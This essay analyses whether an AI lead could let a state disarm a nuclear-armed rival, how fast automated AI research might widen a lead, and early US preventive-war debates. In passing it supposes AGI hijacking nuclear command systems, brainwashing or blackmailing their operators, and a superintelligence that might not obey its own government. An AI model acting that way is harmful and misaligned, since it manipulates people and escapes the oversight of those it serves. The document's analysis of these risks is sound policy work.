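Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, a point Fearon traces to Schelling. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its forces, and therefore on its population and economy. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today North Korea's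 nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and America's far larger arsenal has not forced it to give them up. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AI would not let the leader conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts since then to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A trailing state defending its independence would usually care more than a leader trying to take it away.

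A deterrent that preserves only part of what is at stake can still remove the case for an early strike. In the earlier illustration, the trailing state's chance of winning a war falls from 40 to 5 percent. Fighting now is worth 2 to that state, and the leader can offer it at most 1 today and nothing afterwards. If nuclear weapons guaranteed the trailing state just 12 percent of the disputed prize from the next period on, peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.08, and the trailing state would do better to wait.

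AI would cancel this protection only if it let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire or stop nearly every weapon they launched. Fearon thinks debates about such powers easily turn into Calvinball, the *Calvin and Hobbes* game whose players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything physics allows, no policy offers any protection, and the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

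Fearon then considers what a country could do if AGI were able to break into its nuclear command system and disable it or take it over. The country could cut the system off from all outside networks, which is called air-gapping. He next supposes that AGI brainwashed or blackmailed the people who run the system, or the country's leaders. Fearon admits that he does not know what anyone could do about this, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

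Even if AGI built a perfect missile shield, a country that feared the shield could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory, much as criminals smuggle huge quantities of drugs. To prevent this, AGI would also have to catch every smuggler, which Fearon suggests would be a remarkable feat.

Fearon has no reply to mass manipulation, and his reply to the missile shield would preserve deterrence only at great risk. A government that found a foreign nuclear weapon hidden in one of its cities would face a worse crisis than the one the shield had caused. Fearon accepts that states may create new dangers as they race to restore their deterrents. His argument is about whether the leader could safely disarm or invade a nuclear rival, and the world might still be very tense even if it could not.

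### Why a leader could not be sure of disarming its rival

Fearon argues that randomization is one limit on what any intelligence could do, however advanced. If a general chooses between several plans by tossing a coin in private, no adversary can predict the choice before the order goes out. The toss obeys the laws of physics, but the adversary lacks the detailed information needed to predict it. A country can also randomize the movements of its missile trucks and submarines.

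Complexity also limits a disarming strike, which has to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps. Nobody can rehearse such a strike against a real opponent, whereas the operators of an air traffic control system, which is also very complex, can learn from its failures because it runs every day. AI might produce better simulations, but Fearon points out that a government would have no test data to show whether they were better or badly misleading.

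To find every weapon, an attacker has to combine reports from many kinds of sensor into a single picture, a task known as sensor fusion. Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) Fearon draws on, argues from theoretical computer science that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike is intractable for any computer, and that the defender can make it as hard as it likes by adding decoys. Fearon says only that it may be intractable. That caution seems right, because a problem can be intractable in general and still be solvable in the particular case an attacker faces. The mathematics alone therefore cannot guarantee a deterrent, and decoys are the more practical protection.

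Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examine the engineering in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Submarines are the hardest target. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks nearly all radar, so navies must listen for vessels that make very little noise. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another.

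AI might help find submarines by combining sonar with sensors that detect the magnetic effect of a steel hull and with satellite radar that picks up faint wakes. Winter-Levy thinks this would need an enormous number of underwater drones and sensors, some in waters where the other side could sabotage them. The defender could jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. It could also use similar sensor networks to protect its own submarines, which is easier for Russia and China because theirs generally stay closer to home.

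Destroying every submarine and missile truck is difficult even for an attacker that is very likely to destroy any one of them. Suppose that a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. At 99 percent each, that rises to about 90 percent. If the country also has 100 missile trucks and the attacker has a 99 percent chance against each of those too, its chance of destroying everything falls to about one in three. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

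The chances might not be independent. An AI system that discovered a new way to detect submarines might find all of them or, if the method had a flaw, none. This raises the chance of complete success above the figures just given, but the attacker would be risking its cities on one untested discovery. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept without question a report that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A published summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, says that a first strike that is 95 percent effective leaves 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, which could still do the United States vast harm.

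Instead of searching for submarines, the leader could use cyberattacks to try to cut the links between a rival's commanders and their weapons. Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary, so the leader would have to bomb the rival or overthrow its government before the links came back. Some states also have systems that can retaliate even if an attacker has disabled their command networks.

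Fearon thinks missile defence faces even greater obstacles. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys cost much less than the interceptors fired at them. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. A country that feared better detection at sea could even put missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters could not go. Fearon mentions Lakes Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

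Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a similar view of the decisive strategic advantage that advocates of racing hope for. To dominate a nuclear-armed state, the leader would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require a set of difficult technical conditions to hold at once. Patell and Guest draw on forthcoming work by Coates, who judges it unlikely that being the only state with powerful AI would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, losing the race is much less frightening.

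The comparison with the 1991 Gulf War also seems limited. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that a modern army can crush one that is unprepared for modern battle, but he expects smaller gains against another advanced military. Competent opponents vary their tactics so that no single plan always beats them. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended with the attackers cut off and surrounded. Weisiger argues that AGI might find the best gamble available, but that it could still fail. Drones and other new weapons would also be lost quickly under heavy fire, so factory output would limit what AGI could do with them.

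### Whether the countermeasures would come in time

Almost every reply to the threat of disarmament involves countermeasures by the trailing state, such as isolating its command system, building decoys or hiding more missiles. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, argues that such measures worked in the past because technology advanced slowly. It gives the hypothetical example of the United States acquiring a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet forces became more varied, and Soviet leaders to strike before the Americans did. If the state leading in AI automates military research, the essay argues, it may advance by years or decades before its rival can adjust.

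This is the most serious objection to Fearon's case, and the sceptics concede part of it. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarizes their view that a very fast takeoff could open dangerous windows of vulnerability. Fearon says his main arguments do not depend on how soon superintelligence arrives, but he grants that time lags could matter in conventional war and that a defender would do better with time to build and adjust.

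Whether a state can respond in time depends largely on which countermeasures it needs. It can send more submarines to sea, scatter its missile trucks or disconnect a computer network in days or weeks, but new submarines take many years to build. The leader faces delays too, because it would have to build any new ocean sensors and put them in place without the rival noticing. It would face the least delay with a sudden leap in cyberattack, but that is also the danger that air-gapping, a fairly quick measure, does most to reduce.

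There was a partial window during the Cold War. Winter-Levy says that the American navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States did not attack. This precedent is only mildly reassuring, since the Soviet Union also had many land-based missiles, whereas AI might expose every part of an arsenal at once.

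Some critics think it is futile to reason about countermeasures at all. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Gorillas could not have guessed at rifles, and a list of known obstacles is a poor guide to methods that nobody has imagined.

The analogy weakens any claim to certainty, including Geist's, but it does not give the trailing state a clear reason to attack. A government that cannot foresee what superintelligence would do also cannot know how close the leading state is to a dangerous system, or whether bombing some of its data centres would make any difference. The leading state also cannot know whether a superintelligence would obey it. Unlimited uncertainty about the technology is a much stronger reason for caution about building it than for any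 particular strike.

### When belief in an advantage is enough

Governments will decide whether to attack before anyone knows who was right about superintelligence. Mueller therefore argues that, for deterrence, how fast AGI approaches and what effects it actually has matter less than what decision-makers believe about them.

Among the sceptics, Weisiger expects preventive war over AGI to be unlikely if policymakers share his view of its limits, but expects instability if they believe the more dramatic claims. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, but still think a government might risk nuclear war to avoid a threat to its existence. They place Burdette and Demelash's side at one extreme of the debate and proponents of deterrence through sabotage at the other.

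False beliefs could also do harm without a deliberate decision to attack. Rendall and colleagues think that unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon agrees that this is more likely than a planned disarming strike. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, sees a related danger in how states use AI. He argues that the more confident states are that their nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. A state might hand decisions to machines because it fears it will not have time to make them itself.

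Some signs suggest that the most dangerous beliefs are not yet widespread in China. IAPS reports that influential people there appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China's leaders may be content to let American companies reach AGI first, use espionage to collect the results and then apply them better than the Americans do. They may also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. A government that planned to copy the work of American laboratories would have good reason not to bomb them.

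These views could change quickly if American models improved, because IAPS expects China to have good intelligence on American projects and American security to be too weak to keep China out.

Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash that if the risk of attack is highest when leaders believe AGI will be enormously powerful, then people who try to make leaders take AGI seriously may be making an attack more likely. Clark describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy, who can either inform governments and perhaps alarm them, or keep quiet and hope that AGI turns out to be stabilizing.

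Keeping quiet about the possibility that AGI will be decisive is the weaker choice for researchers, because governments have their own intelligence services and will not depend on them for the news. A government that learns late, when its rival is already making an obvious leap, has less time to protect its nuclear forces or negotiate. Officials who dismiss AI are also unlikely to take AI accidents seriously. What leaders hear matters as much as whether they hear it, because an official who learns only that AGI may be decisive has a reason to panic. Explaining how to keep submarines hidden and command systems isolated gives that official another way to respond.

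### Does Fearon's case remove the motive or only the justification?

Even if Fearon is right, a trailing state that does not believe him may still launch a mistaken attack that kills people. If the state does believe him, the effect depends on how much its fears ease and how risky the attack would be.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a government considers subjugation and nuclear war equally bad. Let *p* be the chance that waiting ends in subjugation, *s* the chance that a strike would prevent it, and *n* the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war. The strike would lower the chance of subjugation by *s* × *p*, so even if it had no other drawbacks, it would be worthwhile only if *s* × *p* were greater than *n*.

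Patell and Guest list three things that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gives each a 50 percent chance, assuming the previous ones are true, then *p* is 12.5 percent. A strike with a 40 percent chance of success is then worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war is below 5 percent.

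Suppose Fearon persuades the same government that the chance of a decisive advantage is 5 percent rather than 50. Its estimate of *p* drops to 1.25 percent, and the highest risk of nuclear war that it should accept drops to 0.5 percent. It is hard to believe that a missile attack on a nuclear power's data centres would carry so little risk, though covert sabotage might. Fearon's argument therefore removes the government's motive for an open attack but not for sabotage. Visible evidence of an intelligence explosion could quickly undo his reassurance, because a government that was certain of subjugation would accept a risk of up to 40 percent.

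Rendall and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to show that a nuclear-armed state may risk war over a shift in power. The Soviet missiles in Cuba would not have taken away America's ability to retaliate, but the Kennedy administration still risked nuclear war, partly because it feared for America's position and reputation. A trailing state might therefore act against a lead in AI even if it was confident that its own deterrent would survive.

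Fearon lists Cuba, Berlin, Kashmir and Taiwan as issues over which nuclear powers might care enough to accept a dangerously high risk of nuclear war. He also thinks AGI could help its first users seize or defend marginal territory, for example if China tried to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A government could accept everything he says about survival and still fear losing such a contest. But it would have less at stake than its survival, so it should be willing to run less nuclear risk.

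Countries can gather evidence on some of the disagreement. Nobody can rehearse a complete disarming strike, but a navy can use its best AI systems to hunt its own submarines, and an army can do the same with its missile trucks. If the systems keep failing, the country has some reason to trust its deterrent, and if they start to succeed, it has a warning and perhaps time to respond. The tests would not reveal what methods a rival had, and because the results would be secret, they would reassure the country that ran the tests more than anyone else.

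What governments do with their forces would be better evidence of their beliefs than their speeches. A trailing state that feared disarmament would probably spread out its missiles, keep more submarines at sea or prepare to launch on warning. One that concentrated on copying the leader's models would show that it expected to have time. Fearon's countermeasures would come too late if automated research could turn an ordinary lead into a working means of disarmament before the rival could send submarines to sea and isolate its command systems. If the leader needed years to build and install the equipment, its rival could keep up without striking first.

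## How fast automated research could widen a lead

A state that sees itself falling behind could use the time it has left to protect its nuclear forces, copy the leader's work or negotiate. How much time it has depends on how quickly the lead grows, and people who fear an early strike expect the lead to grow much faster than people who doubt there will be one.

### How research could speed itself up

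Suppose AI systems do all of a laboratory's research and the laboratory buys no more chips. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last. The balance between these effects depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the laboratory doubles the total research it has done.

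If *r* is 1.5, doubling the total research makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient. The workforce then grows faster than the problems get harder, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.8, the same doubling makes the software only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows.

Chan and colleagues rely on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of three subfields of AI research, in which the central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9. They convert these into a speed using a standard formula from the economics of innovation. Software quality, *A*, improves at a rate proportional to *A* to the power 1 − *β*, multiplied by research labour to the power *λ*. A higher *β* means ideas get harder to find more quickly, while *λ* is the benefit of having more researchers work at once. The returns to research effort, *r*, are *λ* divided by *β*.

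Averaging across the three subfields gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. After full automation, research labour grows in proportion to *A*, so the pace of progress is proportional to *A* to the power 0.39. Each doubling of *A* takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so what would have taken a year at the starting pace takes about five weeks.

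That figure assumes that *r* stays at its estimated level and that nothing else slows progress. The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90 percent credible interval includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of authors on papers, a crude proxy for how many people worked on a problem. Computing power also grew rapidly in the years they studied. Some of the gains they credit to better software may have depended on that growth, in which case *r* would be lower without it. Most estimates, however, leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher.

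The value of *λ* also looks too high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually cap *λ* at 1 because people working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also caps it at 1. If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays at about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months rather than 17.

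The result depends much more on *r*. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07. With that value and *λ* at 1, the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up only after about seven and a half years and some 50 doublings of efficiency. Software would probably reach physical limits long before that. An *r* just above 1 would meet the mathematical definition of an explosion, but it would not give a leading state a sudden advantage.

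Tadepalli also objects to treating many weak researchers as equivalent to a few brilliant ones. He argues that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does with a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. An explosion requires both to improve quickly, because if AI only becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do, the tasks left to people limit the overall pace, and if it only learns new tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work.

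To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to do tasks that the system completes with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. On his assumptions about how research work divides into long and short tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. The resulting estimate of returns for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold.

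Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and 49 percent of them produced an explosion. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency gains. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

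### What could hold it back

Tadepalli's model covers only researchers' labour, not the computing power they need for experiments. Millions of automated researchers could make rapid progress with the chips they have if careful thought can replace many experiments. But if every promising idea needs a large test, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If the laboratories responded by using far more computing per employee, that would suggest that computing and labor can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do so. In the paper's model, if the elasticity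 is above 1, a growing workforce can drive an intelligence explosion without more chips. If it is below 1, the workforce soon runs short of computing power, which makes an explosion implausible.

The first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. The second counts the experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments need more computing power as the models grow. In this model the elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient in the same proportion.

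The data cannot settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each of one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, which suggests that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would affect the results little, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

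Better judgement could help laboratories get more out of the available computing power. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve these predictions. Laboratories could also design experiments that use less computing power, or look for better algorithms that need no experiments at all. But small experiments may be a poor guide to what will work in the largest AI models. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on this point.

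Tasks that resist automation could also stall the process after early progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the work, but further progress then has to wait for another part. Suppose that two steps each account for half the computing power needed to train a model. If AI reduces one step's share to almost nothing and cannot improve the other, training becomes only twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as in designing a new kind of model.

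A shortage of data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI labs have partly got round this in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from attempts that a computer can verify. The same method suits AI research, because an AI system can change code and measure whether it runs faster. It is harder to use in biology, where researchers often have to wait for a laboratory experiment to check a result.

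The remaining limit on speed is the time it takes to train each new generation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that many models treat improvement as continuous, although AI systems improve in steps. With enough feedback, a continuous equation can predict infinite progress by a fixed date. Nobody expects that to happen, and Ord shows that even in theory it would require the time between steps to shrink towards zero. If that time stayed fixed, growth could still be extremely fast, but each step would have to achieve more than the last.

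A laboratory that depended on three-month training runs could complete only two in six months, so to progress at ten times today's pace it would need to get 30 months of today's progress from each run. It could avoid this limit by repeatedly improving a model it had already trained or by finding ways to train faster, but nobody knows how far either approach can go. Ord thinks progress during an explosion would probably accelerate while AI shortened the research cycle, continue at a high but steady rate once the cycle could get no shorter, and finally level off.

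None of these brakes is certain to work. In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Whitfill write that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What is happening inside the laboratories

The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months. To measure this, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The result is more informative about the speed of Anthropic's research than the share of its code that AI writes, which is a poor guide because writing code is only part of the work.

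Even that would not speed up a laboratory much by itself. If the automated 26 percent took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the work would finish about 1.35 times as fast. By the same reasoning, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do over 90 percent of the work. But the share is rising quickly. At the pace of those five months, Anthropic would reach 90 percent in about another year, although the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate.

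AI is also improving at the parts of research that involve judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce research results. Their success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic also compared Claude models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

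OpenAI's researchers have also changed how they work. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. It rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last increase came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures use rather than results, but a company is unlikely to pay this much for tools its researchers find useless.

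Estimates differ on how much all this speeds up AI progress. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that their productivity would have to be about ten times higher still to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. A true fourfold gain would therefore speed up progress a lot by Redwood's estimate, but barely noticeably by Anthropic's.

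Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Models have gained about 6.5 points each time the computing power used to train them rose about 2.7-fold. If better algorithms help as much as more computing power, and if *r* is about 1, each extra point has to make research about 15 percent more productive for progress to keep accelerating, because 1 ÷ 6.5 is roughly 0.15.

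Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, each point corresponded to a compounded gain of about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain per point was probably smaller. But they also expect each point to add more to productivity as models improve, and an average that starts in early 2025 would hide a recent rise.

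Test scores suggest progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast from about April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow about 40 percent faster that October. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Laboratories were also adding chips and staff, so these measures do not show that progress could keep accelerating without such growth. Even so, it would be risky for a rival to plan on today's pace lasting.

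### From speed to a gap between states

Suppose a leading state is six months ahead of its rival, measured in months of progress at today's pace. If the leader's research then runs at ten times that pace for six months while the rival's does not speed up, the leader gains 60 months of progress and the rival gains 6. The gap grows from 6 months to 60, or five years.

The result depends as much on the rival's speed as on the leader's.

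| What happens during the six months | Gap at the end, in months of today's progress |
|---|---|
| Leader at twice today's pace, rival at today's pace | 12 |
| Leader at ten times, rival at today's pace | 60 |
| Leader at ten times, rival at three times | 48 |
| Leader at ten times, rival also at ten times after three months | 33 |
| Both at ten times from the start | 6 |

When the rival starts three months late, the gap still grows from 6 months of progress to 33. But the rival now works ten times as fast, so it needs only 3.3 months to reach the leader's current level, compared with six months at the start. The leader is further ahead in ability but less far ahead in time. Whether the rival is in more danger depends on what the leader can do with much better AI in those 3.3 months.

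Assuming a sudden jump to ten times today's pace also exaggerates the rival's surprise. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the acceleration takes about 17 months. If both states follow that path and the rival starts six months after the leader, the gap grows from 6 months of today's progress to about 26 by the time the leader reaches ten times today's pace. Over the same period, the leader's software goes from 2.5 times as efficient as the rival's to about 50 times as efficient. This is still a dramatic change, but the rival has had well over a year to respond and has been automating its own research for most of that time.

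Ord warns that faster research would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. Yet his phases also imply that the gap could close again. If both states' AI eventually levels off at about the same ability, a rival six months behind would catch up within six months of the leader reaching that level. But the leader might prevent this by using its advantage to stop the rival. The two might also level off at different levels of ability, since Ord thinks an explosion could stall because of limits in the AI that started it.

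### What would narrow the gap

A rival could close the gap quickly by stealing the leader's best model at the end of the six months. But if the rival's research stayed at today's pace, it would be nine months behind again a month later, and it would have to keep stealing to keep up. If the stolen model could do research, it would speed up the rival's work, but the rival's computing power would limit how much. With a fifth of the leader's computing power, the rival could run only a fifth as many copies.

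Published research also helps a rival keep up, because the rival can use a good idea without repeating the failed experiments behind it. Rivals would gain less this way if a leader automated its research and kept the results to itself. Chan and colleagues note that companies use the relevant AI systems internally before releasing them, and that a good deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

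Open models, which anyone can download and run, also help rivals. An Epoch AI estimate from May 2026, cited by Chan and colleagues, puts them about four months behind the best closed models. That delay is short at today's pace, but if the leader were progressing ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, the gap would equal 40 months of today's progress. Rivals also need someone to keep releasing open models, and a developer with a decisive new method might decide not to.

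Chinese developers now make the best open models, so the figure also gives a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States. It suggests that the best publicly available Chinese models trail the best American ones by no more than about four months. That is close to the six-month lead in the illustration, and much smaller than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought might be decisive.

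Released models may not reflect the gap that matters most. If an American laboratory automated its research and used the resulting models only internally, the public gap could remain at four months while the real one grew. A Chinese laboratory could do the same and narrow the real gap. Test scores also leave out computing power, which determines how many automated researchers each country could run. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that both OpenAI and Chinese companies use most of their research computing for experiments. A country short of chips could therefore run fewer automated researchers and fewer experiments. The shortage of experiments would matter much less if thought can replace them, as in Whitfill and Wu's first model.

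The rival's own automation is probably its best protection. It can work even if the leader's security is good and nobody publishes. As the table shows, a rival that matches the leader's pace even three months late cuts the final gap almost in half. A government that expects to automate soon therefore has less reason to fear the leader's head start, while one that cannot get enough chips may expect the gap to keep growing.

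### A lead in AI and a lead in weapons

Five years of progress in AI does not necessarily bring five years of progress in weapons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, which help with AI research, and broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, especially in programming, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. A state could therefore move far ahead in designing algorithms while gaining much less in areas such as military planning, where good data are scarce and nobody can quickly tell whether an answer was right.

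Even very capable AI would need to test and build things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the last century of technology arrives ten times faster. In it, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The paper uses this to show how little time leaders would have to think, but it also argues that fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation would speed up more than those that need slow or expensive experiments. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and designing the bomb faster would not have got those plants built in a few weeks.

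Suppose a new weapon normally takes five years to design and five more to test and manufacture. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total falls from ten years to five and a half. The leader gets the weapon much sooner, but the whole project is less than twice as fast. Its rival also still has five years after the design is finished, which it could use to develop its own version or find a countermeasure. Chan and colleagues mention similar delays from scientific experiments, regulation and the need to create supply chains for specialised materials.

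The delay would be much shorter for software weapons, since a state that discovered a new way to break into computer networks could use it almost at once. The advantage of existing factories might not last either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid technological progress would lead to explosive industrial growth, which would eventually let the leader build new weapons faster as well as design them faster. Existing industry would still have to build the first machines needed for that growth, so the trailing state would probably face a large gap in software well before one in missiles, sensors or submarines.

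## What states have done about a rival's coming advantage, and what they say now

A government that saw a rival pulling ahead in AI would have to decide whether to act on a forecast. Governments have faced similar decisions when a hostile state was about to acquire nuclear weapons or build a large arsenal of them. In the five cases below, the state that considered attacking was already ahead in nuclear weapons. The cases are therefore better evidence about leading states trying to keep an advantage than about trailing states trying to prevent one.

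### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after Hiroshima, and some people wanted it to use its monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a realistic United States would let only close and trusted allies have atomic weapons. He thought that if any other state began to make them, America should destroy that state's ability to do so before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

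President Truman did not take up these ideas, and the military case for them was poor. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not bring about a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. There also seemed to be no hurry, because the CIA still thought that summer that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, though the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

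The test made some officials more interested in a preventive war, since America was still far ahead but its lead was shrinking. The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) how widely this worry had spread through the government by the early 1950s. NSC-68, an April 1950 strategy paper for Truman, forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do grave damage in a surprise attack. It still rejected preventive war, on the grounds that an American attack probably would not force a surrender and that many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

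The argument became public that August, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. Truman answered in a radio address that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". The Air Force suspended the head of its war college after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require America to choose the best moment for a war. By the end of 1954, his administration's basic security policy ruled out preventive war.

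So the United States had a nuclear monopoly and then a large lead, and still let a hostile rival catch up. But it also expanded its own stockpile, from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. A state that decides against attacking can still respond in ways that frighten the other side.

### China's bomb, 1963 to 1969

By the early 1960s the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. President Kennedy feared that a bomb would make China more aggressive in Asia and encourage other countries to build their own. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, and American planners then studied air strikes with conventional bombs and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

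William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified papers to reconstruct the American debate over attacking China's nuclear program in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). A study by Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in April 1964 that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. Even a successful attack would only delay the program, and the planners could not be sure they knew about every site. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, though they left open a strike if war broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

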